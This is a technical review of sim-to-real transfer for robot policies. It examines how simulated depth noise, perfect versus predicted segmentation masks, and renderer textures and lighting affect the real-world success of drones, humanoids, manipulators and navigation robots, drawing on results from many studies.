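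Loquercio and colleagues also tested the policy in simulation on a single pole 1.5 m wide, using either exact depth or stereo depth. The success rate was the same below 10 m/s. At 10 m/s it was 10 percentage points lower with stereo depth, a difference of one flight, since they made ten flights at each speed. Because the policy had trained on stereo depth in both cases, the test shows that it tolerates stereo errors but doesn't show that it had to train on them.

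Lu and Tian (2026) made that comparison in *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner*. They trained a drone's planning network on exact depth, simulated stereo depth, lower-resolution depth, and depth with added holes, noise and occlusions. They tested it on real recordings from a RealSense camera and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance more accurately. None of the changes worked noticeably better than exact depth.

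They then checked the planned paths for collisions against both the depth camera's data and accurate LiDAR data. For the network trained on exact depth, far fewer paths hit obstacles in the camera data than in the LiDAR data. The network was avoiding obstacles as they appeared in its images, but the images were wrong. Most of the collisions were at long range, where the camera placed obstacles too far away. The failures were mainly due to information that the sensor never captured.

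Filling in the missing pixels did help, which agrees with the robot-arm results that holes matter more than noise. But Lu and Tian give no numbers for any of these comparisons, and they scored planned paths on recorded images, not real flights. A drone that turns as it flies may get depth images with holes that the recordings don't contain.

Other drones have flown well after very simple training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Newton's Laws*, trained one on low-resolution depth images of only planes, boxes, spheres and cylinders, and it flew through a real forest at up to 20 m/s. Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Stereo-Planner*, explain that this drone and others like it use coarse images to hide differences in fine structure between simulated and real depth. Their own drone has no depth sensor and plans directly from two colour images. It has reached nearly 8 m/s outside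 the simulator.

### Two humanoids for which the noise mattered

The strongest evidence for simulating detailed noise comes from *Now You See That* (Sun, Su and colleagues, 2026), which trained a humanoid to cross stairs, gaps and platforms using depth images of only 24 by 32 pixels. Its noise model has eight steps, including noise that grows with distance, smooth Perlin noise, random errors of up to 10% in the scale of the depth image, and a check that imitates stereo matching.

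For this check, the simulator renders exact depth from both lenses. For each pixel in the left image, the program finds the corresponding point in the right image and compares the two depths. If they differ by more than a set fraction, between 5% and 20%, the pixel becomes a hole. This produces holes where one lens can't see a surface. Both images contain exact depth whatever the surface looks like, so the check seems unlikely to reproduce holes on surfaces with little texture, although Sun and colleagues say it does.

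To compare methods, they trained a CycleGAN, a network that converts images from one collection into the style of another without matched pairs. It made the simulator's depth images look like real ones but did not change the robot's physics.

| Noise used in training | Average success on realistic-looking depth |
|---|---|
| Weak random noise and 0.1% missing pixels | 43.0% |
| Noise that grows with distance, plus clipping and cropping | 58.0% |
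| Filled holes and random masks | 62.0% |
| All eight steps | 98.9% |
| All except the stereo check | 90.4% |
| All except noise that grows with distance | 92.1% |

Removing the stereo check lowers success by 8.5 points, the largest drop from removing any single step, but using only weak noise cuts success by more than half. The CycleGAN may also have introduced distortions that no camera produces. The real robot succeeded in 88 of 90 trials with the full recipe, but the real trials did not include the weaker recipes.

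Training with noisy depth images does not always prepare a policy to handle them. *CAP* (2026) trains a network with a memory to reconstruct the clean depth image from a corrupted one, and the policy acts on what this network has learned. With heavily corrupted depth in simulation, the G1 humanoid crossed 97.9% of obstacles, compared with 89.2% when training had left out the depth noise. A policy design from *Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which has no reconstruction task, trained with the same noise but crossed 47.6% of obstacles overall and 1.7% of gaps. The two designs differ in other ways too, but learning to remove the noise seems to help much more than just training with it.

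### Can these robots manage without depth?

Simple noise may also suffice because the robot can sense its own joints and balance. In real trials of *CAP*, the robot completed all 20 attempts with a clear camera and 19 of 20 with the view partly blocked. With the camera fully covered, it still climbed the stairs in all five attempts but failed all 15 on platforms, gaps and mixed terrain.

*Hiking in the Wild* found the same pattern in simulation. A policy trained without depth succeeded on 94.5% of attempts up stairs and 99.1% down them, but on only 68.0% of gaps and none of the high platforms. Stairs are therefore a poor test of whether a policy can use real depth, and they account for half of the 90 real-world trials in *Now You See That*.

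But body sensing doesn't always make up for bad images. The policy that Sun and colleagues trained with only weak noise succeeded on 45.3% of attempts up stairs and 42.1% down them. A policy without any depth can do far better, though the robots and stairs differ between the studies. Misleading depth may be worse than none here, as it was for the simulated arm whose policy had trained on complete depth.

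### Are footholds simply bigger targets?

The contrast with robot arms may arise because steps and trees are large, while a grasp needs accuracy to a few millimetres. The geometry partly supports this explanation. With the same assumed field of view, one of Rudin and colleagues' 48 columns covers about 4 cm at a distance of 1 m. The stairs in *Now You See That* are 15 cm high and 30 cm deep, so several pixels cover each step. A scale error of 10% shifts a surface by 10 cm at that distance. The humanoid trained with such errors still walked reliably, but the same shift would make a two-finger gripper miss a cup.

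Coarse depth images evidently don't restrict a robot to large targets. *Echo in the Steps* (2026) reports high success rates for a humanoid on sparse footholds and narrow supports. The robot's software shrinks each depth image from 480 by 270 pixels to 64 by 36, then crops it to 32 by 18. At a distance of 1 m, each pixel covers about 3 cm. The policy has a memory, so it may compensate by combining several views of a foothold.

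Walking can also demand more precision than a simulator suggests. Zhu and colleagues compared policies with and without a penalty for stepping on edges:

| Terrain | Simulated success, with / without penalty | Real success, with / without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Up stairs | 100% / 100% | 10/10 / 8/10 |
| Down stairs | 99.95% / 99.82% | 10/10 / 6/10 |
| Deep gap | 100% / 99.94% | 8/10 / 3/10 |

At the gap, the ground supported an average of 21% of the foot's area without the penalty and 84% with it. Zhu and colleagues attribute the falls to slipping at edges, where simulated contact is unrealistic, so depth errors didn't necessarily cause them. But a robot that plants its foot well inside a step can also tolerate a larger depth error. Some of walking robots' tolerance therefore comes from how engineers train them to place their feet, rather than from the size of the steps.

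The failures in grasping came largely from missing depth rather than small errors, which also weakens the claim about millimetres. How much of the target is lost to a hole in the depth image probably matters more. A hole the size of a fork removes the whole fork but leaves most of a stair visible. Concrete, soil and bark also return more of the camera's light than polished metal does. These studies don't test this explanation directly, as they could by giving a walking robot shiny steps of different sizes.

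### What coarse images cost

Coarse, noisy images can still contain enough information for a robot to cross difficult terrain. Rudin and colleagues first trained a student policy to imitate its teachers. In simulation, the student's success rate was 73.0% on stepping stones and 85.2% on narrow beams, compared with 98.8% and 97.3% for the teacher that had exact ground heights. After reinforcement learning with the same degraded images, the student reached 98.8% and 99.5%. Most of the initial gap must therefore have come from learning by imitation rather than from missing detail in the images.

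However, attempts in which the robot stumbles and recovers count as successes in simulation. Rudin and colleagues report that the robot often missteps on beams and stepping stones, and that the real robot sometimes has to bump into a table before it crouches. They recommend higher resolution and less aggressive noise. The loss in performance can be larger for tasks that need an exact final position. In a simulated task from *VisualMimic*, the teacher left a 20 cm cube an average of 9 cm from its target, while the student, which used depth images, left it 21 cm away.

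It is also not certain that lower resolution helps transfer. Most teams that use coarse images have not tested the same policy with finer ones, and Lu and Tian saw no noticeable benefit from reducing the resolution. Loquercio and colleagues transferred a policy that used 640 by 480 pixel depth images, but they had simulated the stereo matching. Coarse images may be most useful when the simulated noise is crude. They also take less computation to render and process.

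### Hidden steps, grass and glass

Both failures in the 90 trials by Sun and colleagues happened as the robot went down stairs. The edge of the current step partly hides the next foothold, and stereo errors are worst at such edges. Small mistakes are also harder to correct than on the way up because the robot falls forward.

Objects very close to the camera cause a different problem. Rudin and colleagues let their robot approach a box until the box was too close for the camera to detect. The robot could still climb the box if it continued at once, but if it stood still for a few seconds first, it walked into the box because its memory of the obstacle had faded.

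Tall grass can mislead a robot even when the depth is correct. The camera measures the tips of the grass, but the foot sinks through to the ground below. No model of sensor noise covers this mismatch. The robots in *Parkour in the wild* and *CAP* both walked through grass outdoors, probably with help from their body sensing, but neither paper gives a success rate for it.

Glass and water hardly appear in these trials, so their effects can only be inferred. *Parkour in the wild* replaces missing depth with 2 m, the same value as open space. A glass door that returns no depth would look like a clear path, and a shiny puddle could look like a pit. Training with random holes may teach the policy to ignore a small false pit, particularly if it saw solid ground there a moment earlier. This training is unlikely to help with a glass door that is missing from every frame.

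## What happens when perfect object masks are replaced by a real segmentation model?

Replacing a simulator's masks with predicted ones can leave a policy's success rate almost unchanged or cut it by more than half. The drop has been small for robot arms that work on one clearly visible object, but much larger for robots that search buildings, because they have to recognize their target from across a room. Some of that larger drop occurs because the tests run segmentation models on rendered images, although the models were trained mostly on photographs.

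### Why give a policy masks?

A segmentation mask keeps an object's outline and discards its colour, texture and shading, which renderers often get wrong. A cup has the same mask under a bright lamp as in shadow. Some policies receive the mask as an extra image channel that marks the target, and others receive a colour image with everything outside the mask blanked out. Still others receive only object positions or a labelled map that software has computed from the masks.

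Masks also help with new objects. *General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated arms to reach for whichever object a mask marked. The arms reached the target in 99.9% of trials, both for training objects and for new ones.

The simulator's masks have several advantages over those that a segmentation model predicts from a real camera's colour image:

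- Their edges are exact, whereas predicted outlines can wobble, leave out thin parts or spill over onto the background.
- They include every visible object, however small, distant or blurred, and never mark the wrong one.
- Each object keeps its identity from frame to frame, whereas a tracker can confuse two similar cups when one passes in front of the other.
- A partly hidden object keeps its correct label, even if only its handle is visible.
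- They arrive together with the image, whereas a segmentation model needs time to compute them.

### Three navigation methods in six homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three navigation methods in six homes new to all three methods. Each method ran for 60 episodes on a Stretch, a wheeled robot with a RealSense D435i camera. In each episode the robot had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed and stop within a metre of it.

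Two of the methods build a map. Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model trained on photographs, labels the objects in each image, and the depth readings place those labels on a floor plan with 5 cm cells. In the classical method, the robot keeps driving to the nearest unexplored area until the target appears on the map. The modular method uses the same map, but a network trained in simulation chooses where to explore, based on where each kind of object tends to be in a home. The end-to-end method has no map, only a single network that receives colour, depth and predicted masks and outputs the next movement.

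| Method | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The end-to-end robot often detected its target but failed to stop beside it. It also returned to places it had already searched, and it collided with things. The list of episodes shows that it exceeded the limit of 20 collisions in 18 of its 46 failures.

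### Two policies behind one headline

The fall from 77% to 23% combines the scores of two different policies. Gervet and colleagues had trained four variants of the end-to-end method and tried each of them for ten episodes in one real home:

| Variant | Camera settings in training | Segmentation model trained on | Policy training | Simulation | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 77% | 0/10 |
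| 2 | Robot's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 71% | 0/10 |
| 3 | Robot's | Photographs | Imitation, then reinforcement | 61% | 1/10 |
| 4 | Robot's | Photographs | Imitation only | 48% | 3/10 |

Variant 1 scored 77% in simulation. Variant 4 scored 48% in simulation and 23% across all six homes, so it lost 25 percentage points, not the 54 between 77% and 23%. That is still too much to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for its 14 successes in 60 home episodes runs from about 14% to 35%.

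The robot had only 200 steps per episode, compared with 500 in the simulated benchmark, but this doesn't explain the drop either. Only eight of its failures reached the time limit without also exceeding the collision limit, and if all eight had succeeded, the score would have risen to just 37%. Variant 1 may have lost more than the headline figure, because it never succeeded in the real world, but it had only ten attempts.

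Variants 2 and 3 differ only in the segmentation model. Switching to the model trained on photographs lowered success in simulation by 10 points and added one success on the robot. A separate test of the segmentation models explains the direction of both changes. It measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that here counts a detection as correct if the predicted and true masks share at least half of their combined area. On simulated images, the model trained in simulation scored 0.45 and the model trained on photographs scored 0.35. On real images, the same models scored 0.10 and 0.50, respectively.

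The masks that variants 1 and 2 received on the robot had an mAP of 0.10, so they must have been nearly useless. But variant 3 had much better masks and only one more success, so bad masks can't be the whole explanation. The network also received raw colour and depth images, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Gervet and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test an end-to-end policy with masks in place of the colour image.

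They conclude that the choices that raised scores in simulation lowered them on the robot, but they base this on four successes in 40 real episodes. Even the difference between zero and three successes in ten episodes could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.21).

### Why did the modular method do better in real homes?

The modular method avoided some of the simulator's faults in real homes. The Habitat simulator renders 3D scans of real buildings, and flaws in the scans can make objects unrecognizable. Mask R-CNN, the segmentation model, was trained on photographs, so real images suited it better than simulated ones. Segmentation errors caused failures in 10.1% of simulated episodes. In another 5.5%, the robot got stuck in narrow passages, many of which exist only because the scanned floor plan is imprecise.

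The 81% also includes a correction. The modular method officially succeeded in 733 of 1,093 simulated episodes (67%) with predicted masks and in 843 (77%) with the simulator's true masks, which is 10 percentage points higher. Gervet and colleagues added to the 733 another 157 episodes in which the robot had reached an object of the right kind that the benchmark had not labelled as such. This gives 890 successes, or 81%. The correction is reasonable, because a person judging a real episode would count such an object too. But the paper describes it only for the modular method, so the simulated scores of the three methods may not be strictly comparable.

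The improvement from 81% to 90% could be chance, since 54 successes in 60 episodes are compatible with a true success rate of 80% to 95%. A safer conclusion is that the method's success rate dropped little or not at all on the robot.

Depth errors caused five of the robot's six real-world failures, and the sixth was an unsuccessful search. Noise made a doorway appear blocked on the map when the robot approached at an angle, and reflections in mirrors and televisions put objects in the wrong place. The simulator provided perfect depth, so tests in simulation could not have revealed these errors.

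No segmentation error caused the modular method to fail in the real homes, but its masks may still have contained errors. The classical method used the same segmentation model in the same homes, and segmentation errors caused three of its 12 failures.

Bad labels can also carry through a map into navigation. *How To Not Train Your Dragon* (2023) added artificial errors to the true masks in a navigation system with no trained policy. The system succeeded 84.2% of the time with true masks and less than half as often when the error rate reached 50%.

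### The same policy with true and predicted masks

*OVSegDT* (Zemskova, Staroverov and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest measurement. Its policy receives a colour image and a mask of the target, and it learned to navigate with the simulator's true masks. The paper then tests the policy in simulated buildings on kinds of object that were not in its training, using masks predicted by YOLOE, a fast segmentation model that finds objects by name.

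| Masks in the test | Success | Stopped at the wrong object | Ignored the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 69.3% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| YOLOE | 28.8% | 21.2% | 16.6% |
| YOLOE with adjusted thresholds | 35.6% | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, after further training on predicted masks | 44.7% | 12.5% | 15.8% |

With true masks, the policy never stopped at the wrong object, because every marked pixel belonged to the target. Relying completely on the mask therefore worked in training. But when YOLOE marked the wrong object, the policy often drove to it and stopped. The reliance on exact depth in the toy example failed in much the same way.

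The adjusted thresholds set how confident YOLOE must be before it reports an object. A dishwasher needed a threshold of 0.4 to avoid false detections, while a book needed one as low as 0.01 to be detected at all. Further training on predicted masks added another 9 points, so the policy can partly learn how far to rely on them, but it also raised collisions per episode from 20 to 45. The remaining 25-point gap to true masks is probably due mostly to information missing from the predicted masks, though longer training might have reduced it.

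Even poor masks helped with new kinds of object. The policy with unadjusted YOLOE masks succeeded in 28.8% of episodes, compared with 20.2% for a similar policy without a mask input. For familiar kinds, success was 43.6% with predicted masks, even after the further training, and 42.5% without masks. By contrast, policies for simulated arms that were trained on complete depth did worse than colour-only policies once the depth images had holes.

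The size of the target matters too. In a simulated household challenge, *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report (Team KuzHum)* (2024) compared true masks with masks from Detic, another model that finds objects by name. With Detic's masks, the success rate for driving to a small object fell from 55.7% to 19.8%, while the rate for a large piece of furniture fell only from 70.1% to 53.4%. The success rate for placing an object also fell, from 33.0% to 12.7%, though the reasons are less obvious.

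*HomeRobot* (2023), which introduced the task, found that policies trained by reinforcement learning lost more performance than hand-written rules when Detic replaced the true masks. With Detic, the rules did better than the learned policy at searching for an object. These results are consistent with the learned policies having come to depend on perfect masks, but don't prove it.

### Are rendered images unfair to segmentation models?

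All these comparisons of true and predicted masks took place in simulation, where segmentation models trained on photographs do worse than on real images. *LENS* (2026) uses true masks in simulation because it found the detector GroundingDINO unreliable on simulated scenes. The drop in performance from using predicted masks may therefore be smaller on a real robot than in simulation.

*RAAG* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by fine-tuning SAM 3, a recent segmentation model, on simulated images. The system needs masks to locate the object because it steers OpenVLA-OFT, a large pretrained policy, towards gripper positions, relative to the object, that led to success in the past.

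| Simulated test | Policy alone | Steered with true masks | Steered with SAM 3 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects, scenes and positions | 24.0% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| Starting from a failed attempt | 13.1% | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Standard tasks | 93.9% | 98.5% | 97.4% |

Performance drops by at most 1.1 points with predicted masks here. One reason may be that the system reduces each mask to a centre, a main axis and a rough silhouette. If a predicted mask is two pixels too small on every side, its centre hardly moves. It may also help that the pretrained policy still selects the actions, and the steering only influences that selection.

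The result may be too optimistic for a real robot, because the segmentation model was trained on simulated images. Gervet and colleagues' figures show how badly such a model can do on real images. Li and colleagues used the unmodified SAM 3 on their real robot, but this does not provide a direct comparison of true and predicted masks on real images.

### Robot arms that train on true masks

Two recent systems were trained on masks from a simulator and then run on a real arm with predicted masks. *SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the more demanding task. A surgeon holds back tissue with a retractor, a flat metal instrument, and the robot has to take hold of the retractor without letting the tissue slip. The policy was trained on 1,500 simulated episodes. It receives the direction the instrument's flat side faces, along with colour and depth images from a wrist camera in which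 everything outside the instrument's mask is blanked out. On the real robot, SAM 3 tracks the instrument and predicts its mask.

In the other system, Shahriar and colleagues trained a UR10e arm to reach for a marked object, and Grounding DINO supplied the masks on the real robot.

| Task | Simulation, true masks | Real robot, predicted masks |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a retractor | 47/50 | 45/50 |
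| Reaching for familiar objects | 89% | 24/25 |
| Reaching for new objects | 90% | 46/50 |

Neither system's performance dropped measurably when a real segmentation model replaced the perfect masks. The reaching task was easy because the arm only had to come within 15 cm of the object. Shahriar and colleagues also transferred only the best of ten trained policies. Grasping a retractor is a much stricter test, and the robot kept the tissue in place in 39 of 50 attempts (78%).

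Without masks, the retractor policy succeeded in 44 of 50 simulated attempts but only 11 of 50 real ones. The simulated scene contained a hand and some tissue but no model abdomen, surgeon or operating room, so the real background, which masking removes, was new to this policy. Wang and colleagues did not test the main alternative, randomizing the background during training, so the result doesn't show that masks are better than domain randomization.

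The conditions also suited the segmentation model. The robot's camera viewed a single metal instrument from less than half a metre away. The software tracked the first detection it chose and discarded any that overlapped the gripper. Each mask took an average of 0.16 seconds to compute, a delay that matters little when a surgeon is holding the instrument still.

### Training on damaged masks

Wang and colleagues also damaged the simulator's masks during training, so that the policy would not depend on perfect outlines. Only 15% of the training images stayed clean. In the rest, the program made changes such as these:

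- It expanded or shrank the mask and made its edge wobble by several pixels.
- It added false patches along the edge and cut holes inside the mask.
- In 3% of cases, it cut the mask off along a straight line.
- Where an enlarged mask let the background through, it usually filled the gap with random clutter.

It also blanked the images completely in some frames, with a probability that rose to 25% as the gripper closed, to prepare the policy for losing sight of the instrument at close range. Without this step, the real robot grasped the retractor in 88% of attempts instead of 90%, and kept the tissue in place in 68% instead of 78%. With 50 attempts each, neither difference is conclusive.

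Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on undamaged masks, so it's unclear how much the rest of their method contributed. The best evidence that training on imperfect masks helps is still the 9-point gain that Zemskova and colleagues got by using a real model's mistakes instead of artificial damage. Training on artificially damaged outlines can't prepare a policy for a model that confidently marks the wrong object, which was the most common recognition error in their test before they adjusted the thresholds.

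### How a mask can mislead a policy

Even a correct mask can give a policy a shortcut. By the pinhole equation, an object of width W at distance Z covers f W / Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. A policy trained with only one instrument can therefore estimate distance from the mask's width and make little use of the depth input. A handle 1.5 times as wide as the training instrument has the same mask width at 30 cm as the training instrument had at 20 cm.

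When Wang and colleagues tested the robot on a retractor with a thicker, round handle, it grasped the retractor in 58% of attempts. In 15 of its 21 misses, it closed the gripper before reaching the handle. They suggest that the policy treated a wider mask as a sign of a closer object. Training with instruments of different widths would break this correlation between mask width and distance.

Masks also don't help a policy that has not trained with them. When Li and colleagues blanked out everything except the gripper and the object in their pretrained policy's input images, its success on unfamiliar scenes fell from 24.0% to 10.1%. They attribute the drop mainly to the masked images being unlike the policy's training images.

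False masks do particular damage when they determine the reward. Shahriar and colleagues let a real Franka arm learn to reach from scratch, with a reward that grew with the size of the target's mask:

reward = 2 / (1 + e^(−10 r)) − 1,

where r is the share of the image that the mask covers. A mask covering 5% of the image gives about 0.24, and one covering 20% gives 0.76. This encourages the arm to approach the target, as long as the mask is on the target. Grounding DINO produced many false detections in this setting, and the arm learned to pursue those instead of the objects. With masks from Detic, it learned the task in 60,000 steps.

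### What has changed in navigation since 2022?

Later work supports the finding that end-to-end navigation policies transfer badly, but also shows that a map doesn't guarantee success. *Multi-Object Navigation in real environments using hybrid policies* (Sadek, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested a robot that had to find three coloured cylinders in a fixed order. In a scanned copy of the building, one end-to-end policy completed one of ten episodes and another completed three, but neither completed any in the real building. A method with a map completed five episodes in the scanned copy and two in the real building.

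Their segmentation network was trained on the simulator's true masks, whereas Gervet and colleagues' modular method used one trained on photographs. This, along with the harder task, could explain part of the difference. In one episode, the robot also mapped an ordinary white cylinder as a target. Each method was tested in only ten episodes, so the results are a rough guide.

Recognizing the target has become a larger problem as robots search for more kinds of object. *Decide Before You Move* (2026) analysed 600 simulated episodes of a map-based method, of which 422 succeeded. The robot had the target's location wrong in 115 of the 178 failures and right in all but one of the successes, so the search itself was rarely the problem.

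*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of failures on a real robot. A four-legged Spot robot searched a university floor for 11 kinds of object, using YOLOE to propose detections and SAM 3 to check them. It succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45%), compared with 54% for the same method in simulation. However, the simulated test had no small objects. Excluding small objects from the real trials, the robot succeeded in 25 of 48 (52%), so predicted masks on real images did not clearly make it perform worse than in simulation.

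Motion blur at first made YOLOE and SAM 3 miss even large bins, so Chua and colleagues lowered the confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.3 for YOLOE and 0.35 for SAM 3. The robot then found the bins more often, but 15 of its 36 failures were false detections, five of them during searches for a projector. Another 14 were searches that ran out of time, mostly for small or medium-sized objects. Chua and colleagues did not count false detections at the old thresholds, so it isn't certain that the lower thresholds caused the later ones.

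In two further trials, the depth camera did not register a glass wall, and the robot planned a path through it. The robot's collision detection did not react either, so an operator had to stop the robot. Better masks would not have prevented this, because the map depends on depth to show where the robot can drive.

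## Do policies rely on a renderer's textures and lighting?

Many policies rely on a renderer's textures and lighting, but to very different degrees. When only the lighting or background changes inside a simulator, some policies from 2024 and 2025 fail at more than half of the tasks they could do before, while the best ones from 2026 lose only a few percentage points of success rate. A real camera is a harder test because it changes everything about the image at once. Varying the simulator's appearance during training and rendering it more realistically both help on real robots, and they work better together.

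### Early failures and the first randomized images

*Adversarial Discriminative Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies* (Zhang, Leitner and colleagues, 2018) describes an early policy from 2015 that learned in a crude simulator. Shifting the image slightly, adding noise or rescaling its colours made performance fall dramatically. The policy did even worse when its images came from a real camera filming the simulation on a screen. The simulated robot's physics had not changed, so the images must have caused the failure.

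One way to address a policy's reliance on a renderer's textures and lighting is to add some real images to its training. One system estimates the position of a blue block from the picture, then passes only that position to the part that moves the arm. After training in simulation and on 279 real images, 93 of them labelled with the block's position, the arm reached the block in 97.8% of attempts.

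Another approach, domain randomization, needs no real images. It trains on simulated scenes with random textures and lighting, and aims to cover such a wide range of appearances that a real image looks like one more variation, rather than to match the real world. Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone this way, and Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm's vision. Both worked in the real world.

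### How can rendering give an object's position away?

*RoboRender* (2026) describes raw simulated images as having synthetic textures, uniform lighting and an unrealistic background. Many also have only a few materials, constant exposure, and shadows that are either missing or perfectly sharp. Each of these regularities makes some shortcut possible:

- If the cup is the only red object in every scene, the average position of the red pixels gives the cup's position. The policy never has to learn what a cup looks like, and a red cable on a real table can mislead it.
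- On an empty table of uniform colour, any pixel that differs from the table must belong to an object.
- Light from a small lamp weakens with the square of distance. With constant exposure, a surface's brightness therefore reveals how far it is from the lamp. If a real camera brightens the picture by 21%, the estimated distance comes out 9% too short.

Shadows can reveal height in a similar way. Suppose a distant lamp shines at an angle θ above the table. A gripper at height h then casts its shadow at a distance

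s = h / tan θ

from the point directly below it. With the lamp at 60°, a gripper 10 cm above the table has its shadow 5.8 cm away. If the real lamp is at 45°, the shadow is 10 cm away, and a policy that applies the simulator's rule will estimate a height of 17.3 cm. The error shrinks as the gripper descends, so the policy might still succeed, but it would misjudge the approach.

These examples are inferred from geometry, not observed in a particular policy. They still show why a fixed lamp can matter more than a fixed tint, since the lamp makes brightness and shadows informative.

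### What does a change of lighting cost inside a simulator?

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested policies trained on LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks by changing one property of the scene at a time. The lighting tests varied the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows. The background tests varied the textures of the room and the table. A third category, "sensor noise", covers fog, the distortion of a view through textured glass, and three kinds of blur, but not random pixel noise.

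The table gives the success rate on unchanged scenes and the loss in percentage points when one property changes.

| Policy | Unchanged | Lighting | Background | Blur, fog and glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | −72.1 | −51.2 | −57.2 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | −49.7 | −64.6 | −66.9 |
| NORA | 87.9% | −56.9 | −37.4 | −70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | −36.1 | −15.2 | −69.9 |
| π0 | 94.2% | −14.6 | −15.7 | −14.8 |
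| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | −27.1 | −2.8 | −43.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with wrist camera | 97.1% | −11.3 | −4.7 | −20.4 |

Some of the loss in the last column is unavoidable because the strongest out-of-focus blur removes information the policy needs. Its standard deviation is 10 pixels, enough to smear a small object into its surroundings.

Fei and colleagues turned these tests into a benchmark of 10,030 task variants. *DIVA* (2026) reports that 1,142 of them change the lighting, 1,076 the background and 1,601 the image quality. It also reports that a policy may train only on ordinary LIBERO before attempting each variant once.

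Recent policies do much better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0 succeeds in 96.8% of ordinary LIBERO episodes, 94.9% with changed lighting, 94.1% with changed backgrounds and 90.2% with degraded images. Under the same three changes, the policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reaches 98.3%, 93.3% and 84.0%. Both policies do much worse when the camera viewpoint changes, with success rates of 65.7% and 69.7%.

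### Why do some policies tolerate new lighting?

Some policies tolerate new lighting better than others partly because they use a camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. With both views black, they almost never succeeded. Fei and colleagues argue that new lighting mostly alters the outside view, while the close-up view from the wrist stays fairly stable. The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT support this, since new lighting lowers the success rate by 27 points without the wrist camera and by 11 with it. But the original OpenVLA also has no wrist camera and loses 72 points, so other differences must matter at least as much.

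Pretraining is another likely reason. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also reports a policy that held up well under changes of lighting and background, and attributes this to its vision-language model, the large pretrained network that interprets the image and the instruction. Such networks are trained on photographs of ordinary things in all kinds of light. The explanation is plausible, but recent policies differ from older ones in many other ways.

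The policies may also tolerate new lighting because they have memorized where the target object usually stands and need little from the image. When Fei and colleagues moved the object, success fell sharply, and when they changed the instruction to name a different object, the policies usually went on doing the original task. The black frames show that the policies use the image for something, but a small drop in success under new lighting doesn't prove that they see the object well.

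Testing one change at a time also makes policies look more robust than they are. If two changes acted independently, the success rate with both would be

(success with the first × success with the second) / success with neither.

If changed lighting and degraded images affected OpenVLA-OFT independently, its success rate with both would be 85.8% × 76.7% / 97.1%, or about 68%. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each of several pairs of changes and found that success rates were consistently lower than independence would predict. A real room usually differs from the simulator in several ways at once.

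### The same kind of policy with a real camera

The LIBERO-Plus tests use the same renderer before and after each change. Moving a lamp doesn't alter the renderer's shading method, perfect focus or fixed exposure, so these results are weak evidence of how a real camera would affect the policies.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether policies rely on a renderer's textures and lighting, using more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. The team trained OpenVLA-OFT entirely in simulation, with 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as stacking bowls and placing a cup on a coaster. The policy received images from a single colour camera.

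When trained on scenes that never varied, the policy succeeded in an average of 19% of simulated tests with unfamiliar conditions and 7% of real trials. Unfamiliar surroundings were not the main problem on the real robot, because the policy succeeded in only 14 of 120 trials in the plainest real setting, which had a white background, steady light and familiar objects. The cause of these failures could be the images, the physics or a slightly misplaced camera.

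A policy trained with every kind of variation succeeded in 53% of the simulated tests and 38% of the real trials. On the real robot, Jin and colleagues again changed one condition at a time:

| Real condition | Successes |
|---|---|
| Plain setting | 61/120 (51%) |
| Changed lighting | 161/360 (45%) |
| New objects of the same kind | 149/360 (41%) |
| Changed background | 136/360 (38%) |
| Distracting objects on the table | 91/360 (25%) |

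As in the simulator, lighting was a minor problem for a policy that had trained with varied lighting. Clutter did far more damage.

### Does randomizing appearance help on a real robot?

Varying textures and lighting helps, but small changes in geometry helped more in a study by Jin and colleagues. They trained separate policies, each with only one kind of variation, and measured their average real-world success over the five tasks.

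| Varied in training | Real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distracting objects | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

They conclude that spatial variation matters most for transfer. But the ranking depends on how much each property varied, and there is no common scale for comparing 11,000 background textures with a camera that moves by up to 1 cm and a table that moves by up to 3 cm. The result does show that a good part of the apparent visual gap is geometric. A real camera never sits exactly where the simulated one did, and a policy trained with one fixed camera position hasn't learned to tolerate the difference.

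Besides preparing the policy for new tablecloths, varying the background raised success in the plain real setting from 14 to 28 of 120 trials. The policy may have learned to focus more on the objects.

How often the appearance changes also matters. Jin and colleagues normally used one background throughout each demonstration. When they changed it every frame instead, the average real-world success rate rose from 15% to 21%. Changing the camera position every frame raised it from 21% to 27%, while changing the lighting every frame made almost no difference.

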